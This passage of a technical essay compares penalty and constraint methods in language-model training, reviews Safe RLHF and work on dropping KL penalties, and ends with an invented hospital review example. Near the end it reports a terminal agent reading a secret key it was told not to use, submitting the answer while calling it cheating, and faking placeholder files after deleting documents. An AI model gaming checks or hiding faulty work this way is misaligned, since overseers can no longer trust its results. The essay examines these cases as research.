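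This failure is probably less of a concern for language models. If an optimizer can assign any probabilities to the possible replies, average reward and average cost are linear in those probabilities, and a KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave. A correct coefficient then exists, like the 0.594 in the medication example. Real networks can't represent every policy, but *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries under constraints, proves that the gap between the constrained problem and its multiplier version depends mainly on how far the network is from being able to do so. For a large model, then, the harder problem is finding the coefficient and keeping it correct when something else changes.

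Two small experiments by Ramirez and colleagues show how hard it can be to find a penalty coefficient that meets a requirement. In one, a linear classifier had to give class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 values, from zero to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the coefficients came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or less, and the other six raised it to 75 percent or more. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes hit the target, and the five smallest were too slow to reach it in the time available. The constrained classifier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the penalized one that came nearest the target.

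The researchers concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a coefficient that works, and the multiplier settled within that range, at 1.83. So the experiment shows that a good step size is much easier to find than a good coefficient, but it doesn't rule out reaching the target with a penalty. In the other experiment, which limited a network to about half of its weights, the researchers needed seven full training runs to find a suitable coefficient.

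Ramirez and colleagues answer the objection that penalties are simpler by pointing out that the Lagrangian method uses the same training code and added 5 percent to the running time in one test and under 2 percent in another. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, because engineers have to estimate the constrained quantity from small batches and the problem isn't convex. They reply that a penalized problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and only moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. They add that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy the network can represent will meet the limit.

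Another objection is that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They reply that an acceptable trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement. That is true, but a team can also enforce a requirement outside the optimizer by training with a fixed penalty, measuring the omission rate of every finished model, and rejecting any model above 5 percent. Much of the gain in accountability therefore comes from stating a required level and checking it, which a team can do with any training method.

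The argument also does not apply to penalties on only the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, because the limit stays in the optimization problem. In the medication example, penalizing only omissions beyond 5 percent gives a rate of exactly 5 percent with any coefficient above 0.594, so a cautious team could set the coefficient at 2 and stop searching for a better value. If engineers can rule out a violation by construction, as *Guardian* does with its list of permitted actions, they need neither a penalty nor a multiplier.

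### What safe reinforcement learning has learned

Researchers in robotics and control tried these methods before anyone applied them to language models. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot's violations were very high. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A learned multiplier did better, but violations spiked around iteration 350, when the robot first learned to run and the multiplier hadn't yet adjusted.

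Their own algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update and limits how far the policy can move. They prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the limit on the KL divergence of an update, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest expected change in cost from the new policy's actions in any state. In practice the bound can be very loose. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, it allows a cost of 140 above the limit. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee would be empty. CPO did stay close to its limits in the experiments, which is better evidence for it than the theorem.

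That evidence didn't fully generalize to harder tasks. Safety Gym is a set of 18 simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, with a new random layout in every episode. Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's first author, found that CPO performed poorly there compared with simple Lagrangian methods. They recommend judging an algorithm by its final policy's reward and cost, and by its average cost over training. *GUARD* (2023) is a later benchmark built on Safety Gym.

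The Lagrangian method's main weakness is oscillation. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit, by which time it may be far too high. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Their remedy is to set the multiplier with a PID controller:

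λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of past excesses, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. The ordinary method uses only I. If omissions jump from 4 to 7 percent against a limit of 5, I grows by 0.02, but the other terms immediately raise the multiplier by 0.02 · K_P + 0.03 · K_D. In Safety Gym, the Δ term damped the oscillations while keeping rewards high. Increasing K_I also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

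When the cost has settled at its limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so the extra terms don't change the solution, and damping is a stabilizer by the strictest of the earlier tests. However, when a robot learns in a real factory, every violation during training is a collision, so damping affects how many people the robot hits. A language model's bad replies during training usually reach nobody, but a team that saves a checkpoint at the wrong point in a cycle could release a model whose cost is well above the limit.

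### What an average limit permits

A standard constrained MDP limits the average cost. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the value that Stooke and colleagues used for Safety Gym's simplest robot. An agent with a cost of 25 in every episode meets this limit, and so does an agent with no cost in 99 percent of episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the rest.

| Measure | 25 every time | 2,500 in 1% of episodes |
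|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Chance that an episode costs more than 100 | 0% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

Both agents meet the limit, though the first may only brush against things while the second occasionally causes a disaster. Ray and colleagues note that constrained MDPs can also limit the quantities in the table's other rows, or the expected cost in each state separately. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) makes the same criticism of average limits and proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. This measure distinguishes an agent that touches a hazard ten times, for one step each time, from an agent that stays in it for ten steps.

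Limiting the average is harmless when every violation is equally bad. In the medication example, each omission counts as 1, so the average is the omission rate. But when violations differ in severity, a policy can offset a rare catastrophe by avoiding many small faults. Limits on the tail fix this but need more data. If a team samples 1,000 replies, the worst 1 percent is only ten replies, so the multiplier would depend on a very noisy estimate.

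### Safe RLHF

A team that uses constraints must still decide what counts as harm. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem from the reward to the cost function. They reply that a team can learn costs from human judgments, just as it learns rewards, and conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For instance, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

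*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for a language model. (Earlier that year, *BeaverTails* had applied a Lagrangian version of PPO to the same starting model, Alpaca-7B.) Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful replies positive scores and safe replies negative ones.

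Separating the questions about helpfulness and safety made them easier to answer. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

At first the researchers wrote the constraint as they meant it, with a cost of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they relaxed it to a limit on the average cost. The multiplier update is

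ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

which works like the earlier rule but never lets λ reach zero.

They trained the model in three rounds, collecting new preference data and fitting new reward and cost models in each. From the second round, they also added prompts that had drawn harmful replies from the model. Human labelers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose a lot. The new data and prompts must account for some of the improvement, so the drop in harmful replies doesn't measure the effect of the constraint alone.

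For a more direct comparison, the researchers trained models on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. A weight between those tested could have closed some of the gap, since a correct fixed weight should exist for a flexible enough model, but finding it would have meant training more models.

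This design makes value-laden choices that are easy to miss. The 14 harm categories include terrorism and child abuse, but also "Controversial Topics, Politics". The design combines them all into one cost with one multiplier, so the optimizer can offset a little more of one harm with less of another. A team that considers some harms much worse than others would need separate costs and limits for them.

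The limit changed from 0 in the first round to −3 in the later two. Dai and colleagues list this in a table of hyperparameters, near the multiplier's step size. Ramirez and colleagues say that changing a stated level is a visible change to the problem, but here a reader has to know which row to look for. The limit is also hard to interpret because it applies to the average score. If harmful replies score 5 and safe ones score −5, a limit of 0 allows half of all replies to be harmful, and a limit of −3 allows 20 percent. But if the policy learns to write safe replies that score −10, the same limit of −3 allows 47 percent. The model's measured rate was far lower, at 2.45 percent, but the constraint didn't ensure that. Scoring each harmful reply 1 and every other reply 0 would have made the limit a maximum rate of harmful replies, which anyone could check.

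### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work keeps the basic design and extends or fixes one part of it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text, and keeps the same multiplier update. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses oscillation by modifying the updates to both the policy and the multiplier. It also warns that some existing theory assumes training reaches the exact best policy, which may not happen with large networks.

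Other successors change the requirement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on average cost, and replaces that limit with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights. The balance would be a setting of the deployed system, so a team would have to control who can edit it.

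Some recent work still uses fixed weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models to look up safety rules when needed, and added the rewards for safety and compliance together. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 69 to 99 percent safe replies on average across five benchmarks, while wrongful refusals fell from 5.1 to 4.3 percent.

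This is a good result for a method with no constraint, probably because the two goals rarely conflicted. On harmful prompts only safety earned a reward, so the policy had nothing to gain by complying. The goals could conflict on prompts that are harmless but sound sensitive. There, safety was worth 0.5 and compliance 1.0, so an unsafe answer that complied would earn twice as much as a safe refusal. Wang and colleagues might have good reasons for that ratio, but the judgment behind it is unstated, and a reviewer has to work it out from the reward formula.

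### Whether the limit holds after training

A constraint limits only the quantity measured in training, on the prompts used in training. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet a limit on its training data and violate it on new data. They reply that penalties have the same problem, which is true but doesn't help a hospital that needs the limit to hold on new data.

Constrained training can make this problem more likely to matter, because a policy usually earns the most reward by using its whole allowance. The medication policy stops at exactly 5 percent omissions, so even a slight increase puts it over the limit. Achiam and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding a safety margin to the cost, based on the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. A team can also train to a stricter limit than the one it needs. It can be 95 percent confident that the omission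 rate is below 5 percent if it finds no more than 38 omissions in 1,000 fresh replies.

A change in the mix of prompts can do more damage than sampling error. Suppose 10 percent of training prompts ask about doses, and the model omits the warning on 32 percent of those but only 2 percent of the others. The overall omission rate is exactly 5 percent. If a hospital deploys the same model and half of its questions are about doses, the rate rises to 17 percent. Separate limits for different kinds of question would prevent this, provided the team thinks of the right kinds in advance. OpenAI listed such shifts among the open problems when it released Safety Gym. Dai and colleagues name a related gap in their own work, which trained only on single replies and not on longer conversations.

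The cost model may also be wrong. On test data, the cost models from the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF misclassified about 15 percent of replies when sorting them into safe and harmful. The optimizer can exploit such errors, as it does those in a reward model, so that the measured cost stays under the limit while real harm rises. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, which were trained on replies from much older language models. Such a cost model could easily miss kinds of harm that a newer model causes but that were absent from those replies.

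The final check therefore needs people, or at least a judge not used in training, to count violations on prompts like those users will send. It should report the violation rate for each kind of question as well as the average.

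## Changing or removing a term without losing what it protected

Removing a term removes all its effects, including those nobody documented. The main current example is the KL penalty to a reference model, which many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents omit. Other methods now stabilize training in its place, but they don't pull the model toward the reference model's behavior.

### Recipes without a reference model

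For the reasoning stage of reinforcement learning, the developers of GLM-5, a large model for coding and agent work, started from IcePop, a technique added to GRPO, and removed its KL term. The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), briefly gives the reason as "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes, from the trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K2* (2025) to the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026), have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

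Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a more useful account in *TMAX* because they tried the penalty and described what happened. They trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, which often takes 20 or more turns. Their main model was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, trained on about 14,600 generated tasks with automatic checks. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. The June 2026 version of the paper reports this without figures, and the current version leaves it out.

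A lower reward doesn't always mean a worse model. For a later version, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review the original tasks. It flagged 76 percent for checks too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job, and another 11 percent for exposing the answer or the tests. The researchers then repaired or dropped the faulty tasks. Some of the extra reward earned without the penalty may therefore have come from passing weak checks. Lambert attributes the penalty's decline to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, but that also depends on how good the checks are.

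### Drift from the sampling policy

In large training systems, one program generates replies using a copy of the model called the sampling policy, and another computes the updates. Both run the same model, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gap grows if training doesn't wait for new samples, because the sampling policy is then a few updates old. If the model being trained drifts too far from the sampling policy, the updates use replies that no longer represent what the model does, and training can collapse.

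*GLM-5* handles this by comparing each token's probability under the two policies and ignoring the token if the ratio is below 1/2 or above 2. *TMAX* uses Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which ignores a token if an estimate of the divergence exceeds 0.1. For a single token, the estimate is the difference between the two probabilities. The two rules can disagree:

| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | *GLM-5* rule | *TMAX* rule |
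|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | Ignore | Use |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | Use | Ignore |

(*GLM-5* calls its bound of 2 "β". A team that copied it as a KL coefficient would get a very different recipe.)

Both teams also corrected numerical errors directly. Ivison and colleagues computed the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic, which greatly reduced the largest gaps between the two programs. The *GLM-5* developers switched to a slower operation that gives the same result every time, because the faster versions had ruined training within a few steps. These changes are clearly stabilizers, because nobody would choose them for their effect on a model's behavior.

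Long tasks make the problem worse. In *TMAX*, instability didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than five turns, and it increased after 10. Lambert, who also worked on *TMAX*, concludes that drift from the sampling policy, rather than from the starting model, now causes the failures that matter most in agent training.

A limit on drift from the sampling policy can't preserve the starting model's behavior, because the sampling policy moves too. Suppose the starting model gives a medication warning 90 percent of the time, and a faulty reward lowers the odds of a warning by 1 percent at every update. Even if the samples are four updates old, the current and sampling policies' probabilities differ by only about 4 percent, so neither rule ignores any tokens. After 700 updates, fewer than 1 percent of replies include the warning. If the faulty reward favors the answer without the warning by 0.3,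 a KL penalty to the starting model with β at 0.1 would have stopped the decline at 31 percent.

How much protection a team loses by removing the KL penalty is debatable. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty may mostly keep sentences natural and do little to constrain a model's long-term plans. If so, a model could exploit its reward while still writing well. Liu and colleagues' judge experiments fit this view, since their policies hacked the reward at every KL coefficient they tried. But in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment that harmful training data caused, so the penalty can protect more than wording.

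The *GLM-5* developers did restore a pull toward earlier models, in a separate stage. They found that training on one objective after another could erode earlier skills, so they finished by training the model to match its own earlier checkpoints. For each token that the model samples, the training signal is

ln π_teacher − ln π

where π_teacher is the earlier checkpoint's probability. Averaged over the model's own samples, this is −KL(π ‖ π_teacher). The developers therefore removed a KL penalty from one stage and used KL divergence as the whole objective of another. The prompts come from the data used to train the earlier checkpoints, so the stage mainly restores behavior that those prompts bring out. If none of them calls for a refusal, nothing in the method directly protects refusals.

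### Whether safety suffers

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. Their theorem starts from the tilted optimum. Suppose each way of attempting a task has a probability g of succeeding and a probability s of being safe, and let w = exp(g/β). The best policy weights each attempt by w, so average safety becomes E[s · w] / E[w]. Subtracting the reference policy's average safety, E[s], gives

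change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the averages and the covariance are over the reference policy's attempts. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

The result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose the reference policy deletes old records without asking in 10 percent of attempts. If asking has no effect on success, the rate stays at 10 percent. If not asking raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8, the best policy deletes without asking 23 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.96 percent of the time at β = 0.01. Cho and colleagues used even smaller coefficients, 0.0001 for 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

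They also prove a bound for cases where independence fails: the change in safety is at most √χ², where χ² measures the best policy's divergence from the reference. With a small β, this bound allows large changes. If the reference solves a problem with probability A and the best policy always solves it, χ² is 1/A − 1. When A is 50 percent, the bound is 1, which allows safety to fall from 100 percent to zero. When A is 90 percent, the bound still allows a fall of 33 percentage points.

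The theorem also treats each prompt separately. In a real network, the same parameters produce replies to all prompts, so a reward for mathematics can affect replies to harmful requests. The formula also does not cover β = 0, where the objective does not distinguish between safe and unsafe attempts that succeed equally often.

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models with their starting models on five sets of harmful prompts. The share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 points on average. It rose by almost 25 points for two models that other groups had trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The table shows the results for the largest set, 1,000 prompts from *BeaverTails*.

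| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
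| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On these prompts, the average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which complied with most harmful requests before training and so had little safety to lose. The other four RLVR models all got worse, though three of the changes are small enough to be noise. The 32-billion-parameter model got worse by 5.8 points, about four standard errors, but showed no clear change on the four smaller sets. So the claim that RLVR leaves safety unchanged is weakest for models that already refuse most harmful requests, which are the ones most teams would start from.

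The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, RLVR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 13.3 to 16.7 percent, a gain of one problem. The supervised models reached 53.3 and 60.0 percent. RLVR may have preserved safety partly because it changed this model so little.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can become less safe after training on harmless reasoning data while keeping or improving its reasoning ability. They studied only supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning, then tested them on 300 harmful prompts. The share of harmful replies rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter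 model. The effect didn't meet their criterion for reasoning-induced misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the two affected models by training simple classifiers on their internal activations. After fine-tuning, the classifiers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but could no longer predict which requests the model would refuse. They conclude that the model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer acts on that recognition. They also found that the direction in the activations associated with correct reasoning points slightly away from the one associated with refusing. The RLVR theorem does not account for this kind of link between tasks.

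Reinforcement learning might disturb such links less, since it tends to stay close to the starting policy even without a penalty. Lambert cites a finding that forgetting closely tracks the KL divergence from that policy. In one navigation test with changed instructions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 percent. This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns skills rather than refusals.

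The two safety papers are compatible, since both found that supervised training on reasoning can do harm. Neither compares reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty or covers long tasks with tools, so it is still unknown whether current agent recipes make models less safe by dropping the penalty.

A small check in *TMAX* suggests what to look for after removing a penalty. The trained agent was asked to break a cipher by analysis, but it read the secret key from the program instead. It called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the answer anyway. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. *TMAX* does not report the same check for the starting model or for a run with a penalty, so these cases don't show that removing the penalty caused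 the behavior. They do show why we should doubt the assumption of independence for agents, because a forbidden shortcut is often tempting when it could raise the chance of passing.

### A review procedure

A team that wants to change or remove a term can review the change in six steps:

1. List every term and setting, with its purpose.
2. Vary the term and its reference separately.
3. Compare runs at equal task reward, over several random seeds.
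4. Measure behaviors that the reward does not score.
5. Name what will replace any protection that the change removes.
6. Record who may change the term.

The list should include settings outside the objective, such as the reward scale, the number of steps and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. A term can have several purposes, and the team should record each one separately, because a replacement may cover only some of them. If nobody remembers a term's purpose, the five tests can help find it.

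Recent recipes often drop the KL penalty and add a token filter at the same time. Comparing results before and after can't show which change had which effect, so the team needs runs with both changes, with neither, and with each alone. A further run with a different reference model shows whether the penalty's effect depends on which model it pulls toward. Before these runs, the team should check that its code applies the penalty as written, since removing a penalty that never worked would change nothing.

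A team can test what a penalty does by comparing runs with and without it at equal task reward. The run without the penalty usually learns faster, so after the same number of steps it has also moved further from the starting model. If it reaches a task score of 70 percent at step 200 and the penalized run gets there at step 500, those are the checkpoints to compare. If they behave the same way, the penalty was mainly slowing training, and stopping earlier could replace it. If they behave differently, the penalty was changing what the model learned. The team should use a task score it trusts, because a run can also reach 70 percent by exploiting weak checks. It should also compare the final models, since users will get one of those.

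**Sample size.** Small changes in rare behaviors need many prompts. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts for each run is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To detect a fall in refusals from 98 to 96 percent, a team needs about 1,140 prompts per run. Detecting a fall to 97 percent takes about 3,800. With 300 prompts, the number Zhu and colleagues used, refusals would have to fall to about 93.4 percent for the team to have the same chance of detecting the change.

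More prompts can't make up for too few seeds. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs that differ only in their seed, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from the seeds alone. Averaging over five seeds per configuration reduces that to 0.6 points. Running more seeds is expensive. Ivison and colleagues estimate that hosting the terminals for one run of their 9-billion-parameter model on a commercial service would cost roughly $3,150, so 25 runs would cost about $79,000, excluding training hardware. A team could use smaller models to identify which terms need the full comparison, although a safety effect may not appear at every size.

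Useful measures of behavior outside the reward include refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, warnings, requests for permission before destructive actions, and honesty about unfinished work. Results can also depend on test conditions. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found in *Beyond SFT* that Qwen3-8B's safety score on questions about deception was 0.90 when it answered directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first. Cho and colleagues found that the wording around a prompt also changed how harmful the replies were. The team should therefore test the mode that users will get and keep the prompt format the same for every run.

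Averages from the training log are not enough to check whether changing or removing a term has caused harm. Microsoft (2026) describes an instability in agents that begins when a tool's output puts the model in a situation the reference policy rarely encounters. This instability can build up over a long task without showing in average reward, entropy or KL divergence. A team that has removed the KL penalty can still compute the divergence from the old reference on saved checkpoints. Reading the replies where a checkpoint and the reference differ most is an easy way to find a protection that nobody listed.

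If the removed term protected a behavior, the team should choose a replacement that addresses that behavior directly. Zhu and colleagues propose a penalty on movement along the internal direction associated with refusing. The penalty restored safety in the two affected Qwen models and kept their reasoning scores, but the first version sometimes shifted the change into layers it didn't cover, so they had to extend it. Jia and colleagues used a safety reward in reinforcement learning, which improved both safety and mathematics scores in an early comparison. Their algorithm includes a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that a safety reward can replace one.

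A replacement also needs testing on the model being trained. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same safety data, the average safety score rose by 0.39 for one and by 0.02 for the other. The model that gained more had started with the lower score but ended with the higher one.

The record should name a person or role for each value-laden line, so that an engineer knows whom to ask for permission to change it. It should also list the events that reopen a decision, such as a new reward scale, a longer run or a different mix of prompts.

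### A worked configuration

The following configuration and results are invented. A hospital is training an assistant that answers staff questions about medication and updates records through tools. The reward comes from automatic checks on the records, minus a small penalty for long replies. The engineers want to adopt parts of a recent agent recipe and submit eight configuration lines for review.

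| Line | Now | Proposed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to the fine-tuned model (β) | 0.02 | 0 | Hold until something else protects warnings |
| Token filter on drift from the sampling policy | None | Ratio of 1/2 to 2 | Approve as a stabilizer |
| Entropy bonus | 0.001 | 0.001, fading to 0 | Approve as a stabilizer |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0 | Approve as a stabilizer |
| Training steps | 400 | 1,000 | Approve with behavior tests every 100 steps |
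| Checkpoint rule | Best task score | Best task score | Change to the best score among checkpoints that meet every limit |
| Cost per 100 tokens of reply | 0.05 | 0.10 | Send to the chief pharmacist as a preference term |
| Records deleted without confirmation | At most 0.1% of tasks | At most 0.5% of tasks | Reject unless the patient safety officer agrees |

The KL penalty's purpose in the log is "stability." To test this, the team trains five configurations with five seeds each. It measures behavior when each run first reaches a task score of 70 percent, using 1,140 harmful requests and 1,140 medication questions that call for a warning. The original reference gives the warning 98 percent of the time, and the alternative reference gives it 90 percent of the time.

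| Configuration | Collapsed by step 1,000 | Refusals | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 1 of 5 | 98% | 95% |
| KL penalty and token filter | 0 of 5 | 98% | 95% |
| Token filter | 0 of 5 | 98% | 81% |
| Neither | 4 of 5 | 98% | 82% |
| KL penalty to the alternative reference, and token filter | 0 of 5 | 98% | 77% |

The log was partly correct. Most runs collapse when both terms are removed, and the filter alone prevents this, so it can replace the penalty as a stabilizer. Of the two, only the penalty preserves the warnings, and the result changes with the reference, so the penalty was also acting as an unwritten requirement. Refusals are the same in every configuration, so the team has no evidence that the penalty was protecting them.

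The reward deduction for long replies explains the loss of warnings. A warning takes about 40 tokens, so omitting it raises the reward by 0.02, and the automatic checks don't detect the omission. With β at 0.02, that gain divides the odds of a warning by e, which lowers the warning rate from 98 percent to 95. Without the penalty, nothing offsets the gain, and in the runs with only the filter, warnings keep falling after the 70 percent checkpoint. The proposed increase in the length deduction would double the gain, and warnings would fall to 87 percent even with the penalty in place. The length deduction therefore goes to the chief pharmacist, although the engineers had listed it as a formatting choice.

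The engineers propose to stop penalizing the tokens in a warning. The chief pharmacist accepts this but also wants a limit on omitted warnings, because some other part of the reward might discourage warnings later. They agree that at most 5 percent of replies may omit a needed warning, and the team adds this limit to training as a constraint. The team then repeats the runs without the KL penalty. If every seed meets the limit on new questions, the team can set β to zero.

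Of the remaining lines, the entropy bonus and weight decay need less work. The entropy bonus is tiny and now fades out before training ends. At a low learning rate, weight decay does very little in a run this short, so one run without it is enough to check. The extra 600 steps need more care because they give every small error in the reward more time to affect the model. The engineers get the longer run, but a later checkpoint replaces an earlier one only if it passes the same behavior tests.

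The limit on deletions is the only line that was already a written requirement. The engineers want to relax it because agents that ask for confirmation finish fewer tasks. That is a real drawback, but a higher task score alone can't justify the change. The new limit would allow 50 unconfirmed deletions per 10,000 tasks instead of 10, and the patient safety officer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

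The final record for the KL penalty reads: "The penalty has been removed. The token filter now provides stability, and the 5 percent limit provides the warnings. Engineers may adjust the filter, but only the chief pharmacist may change the limit. The review must be repeated if the reward, the run length or the mix of questions changes."
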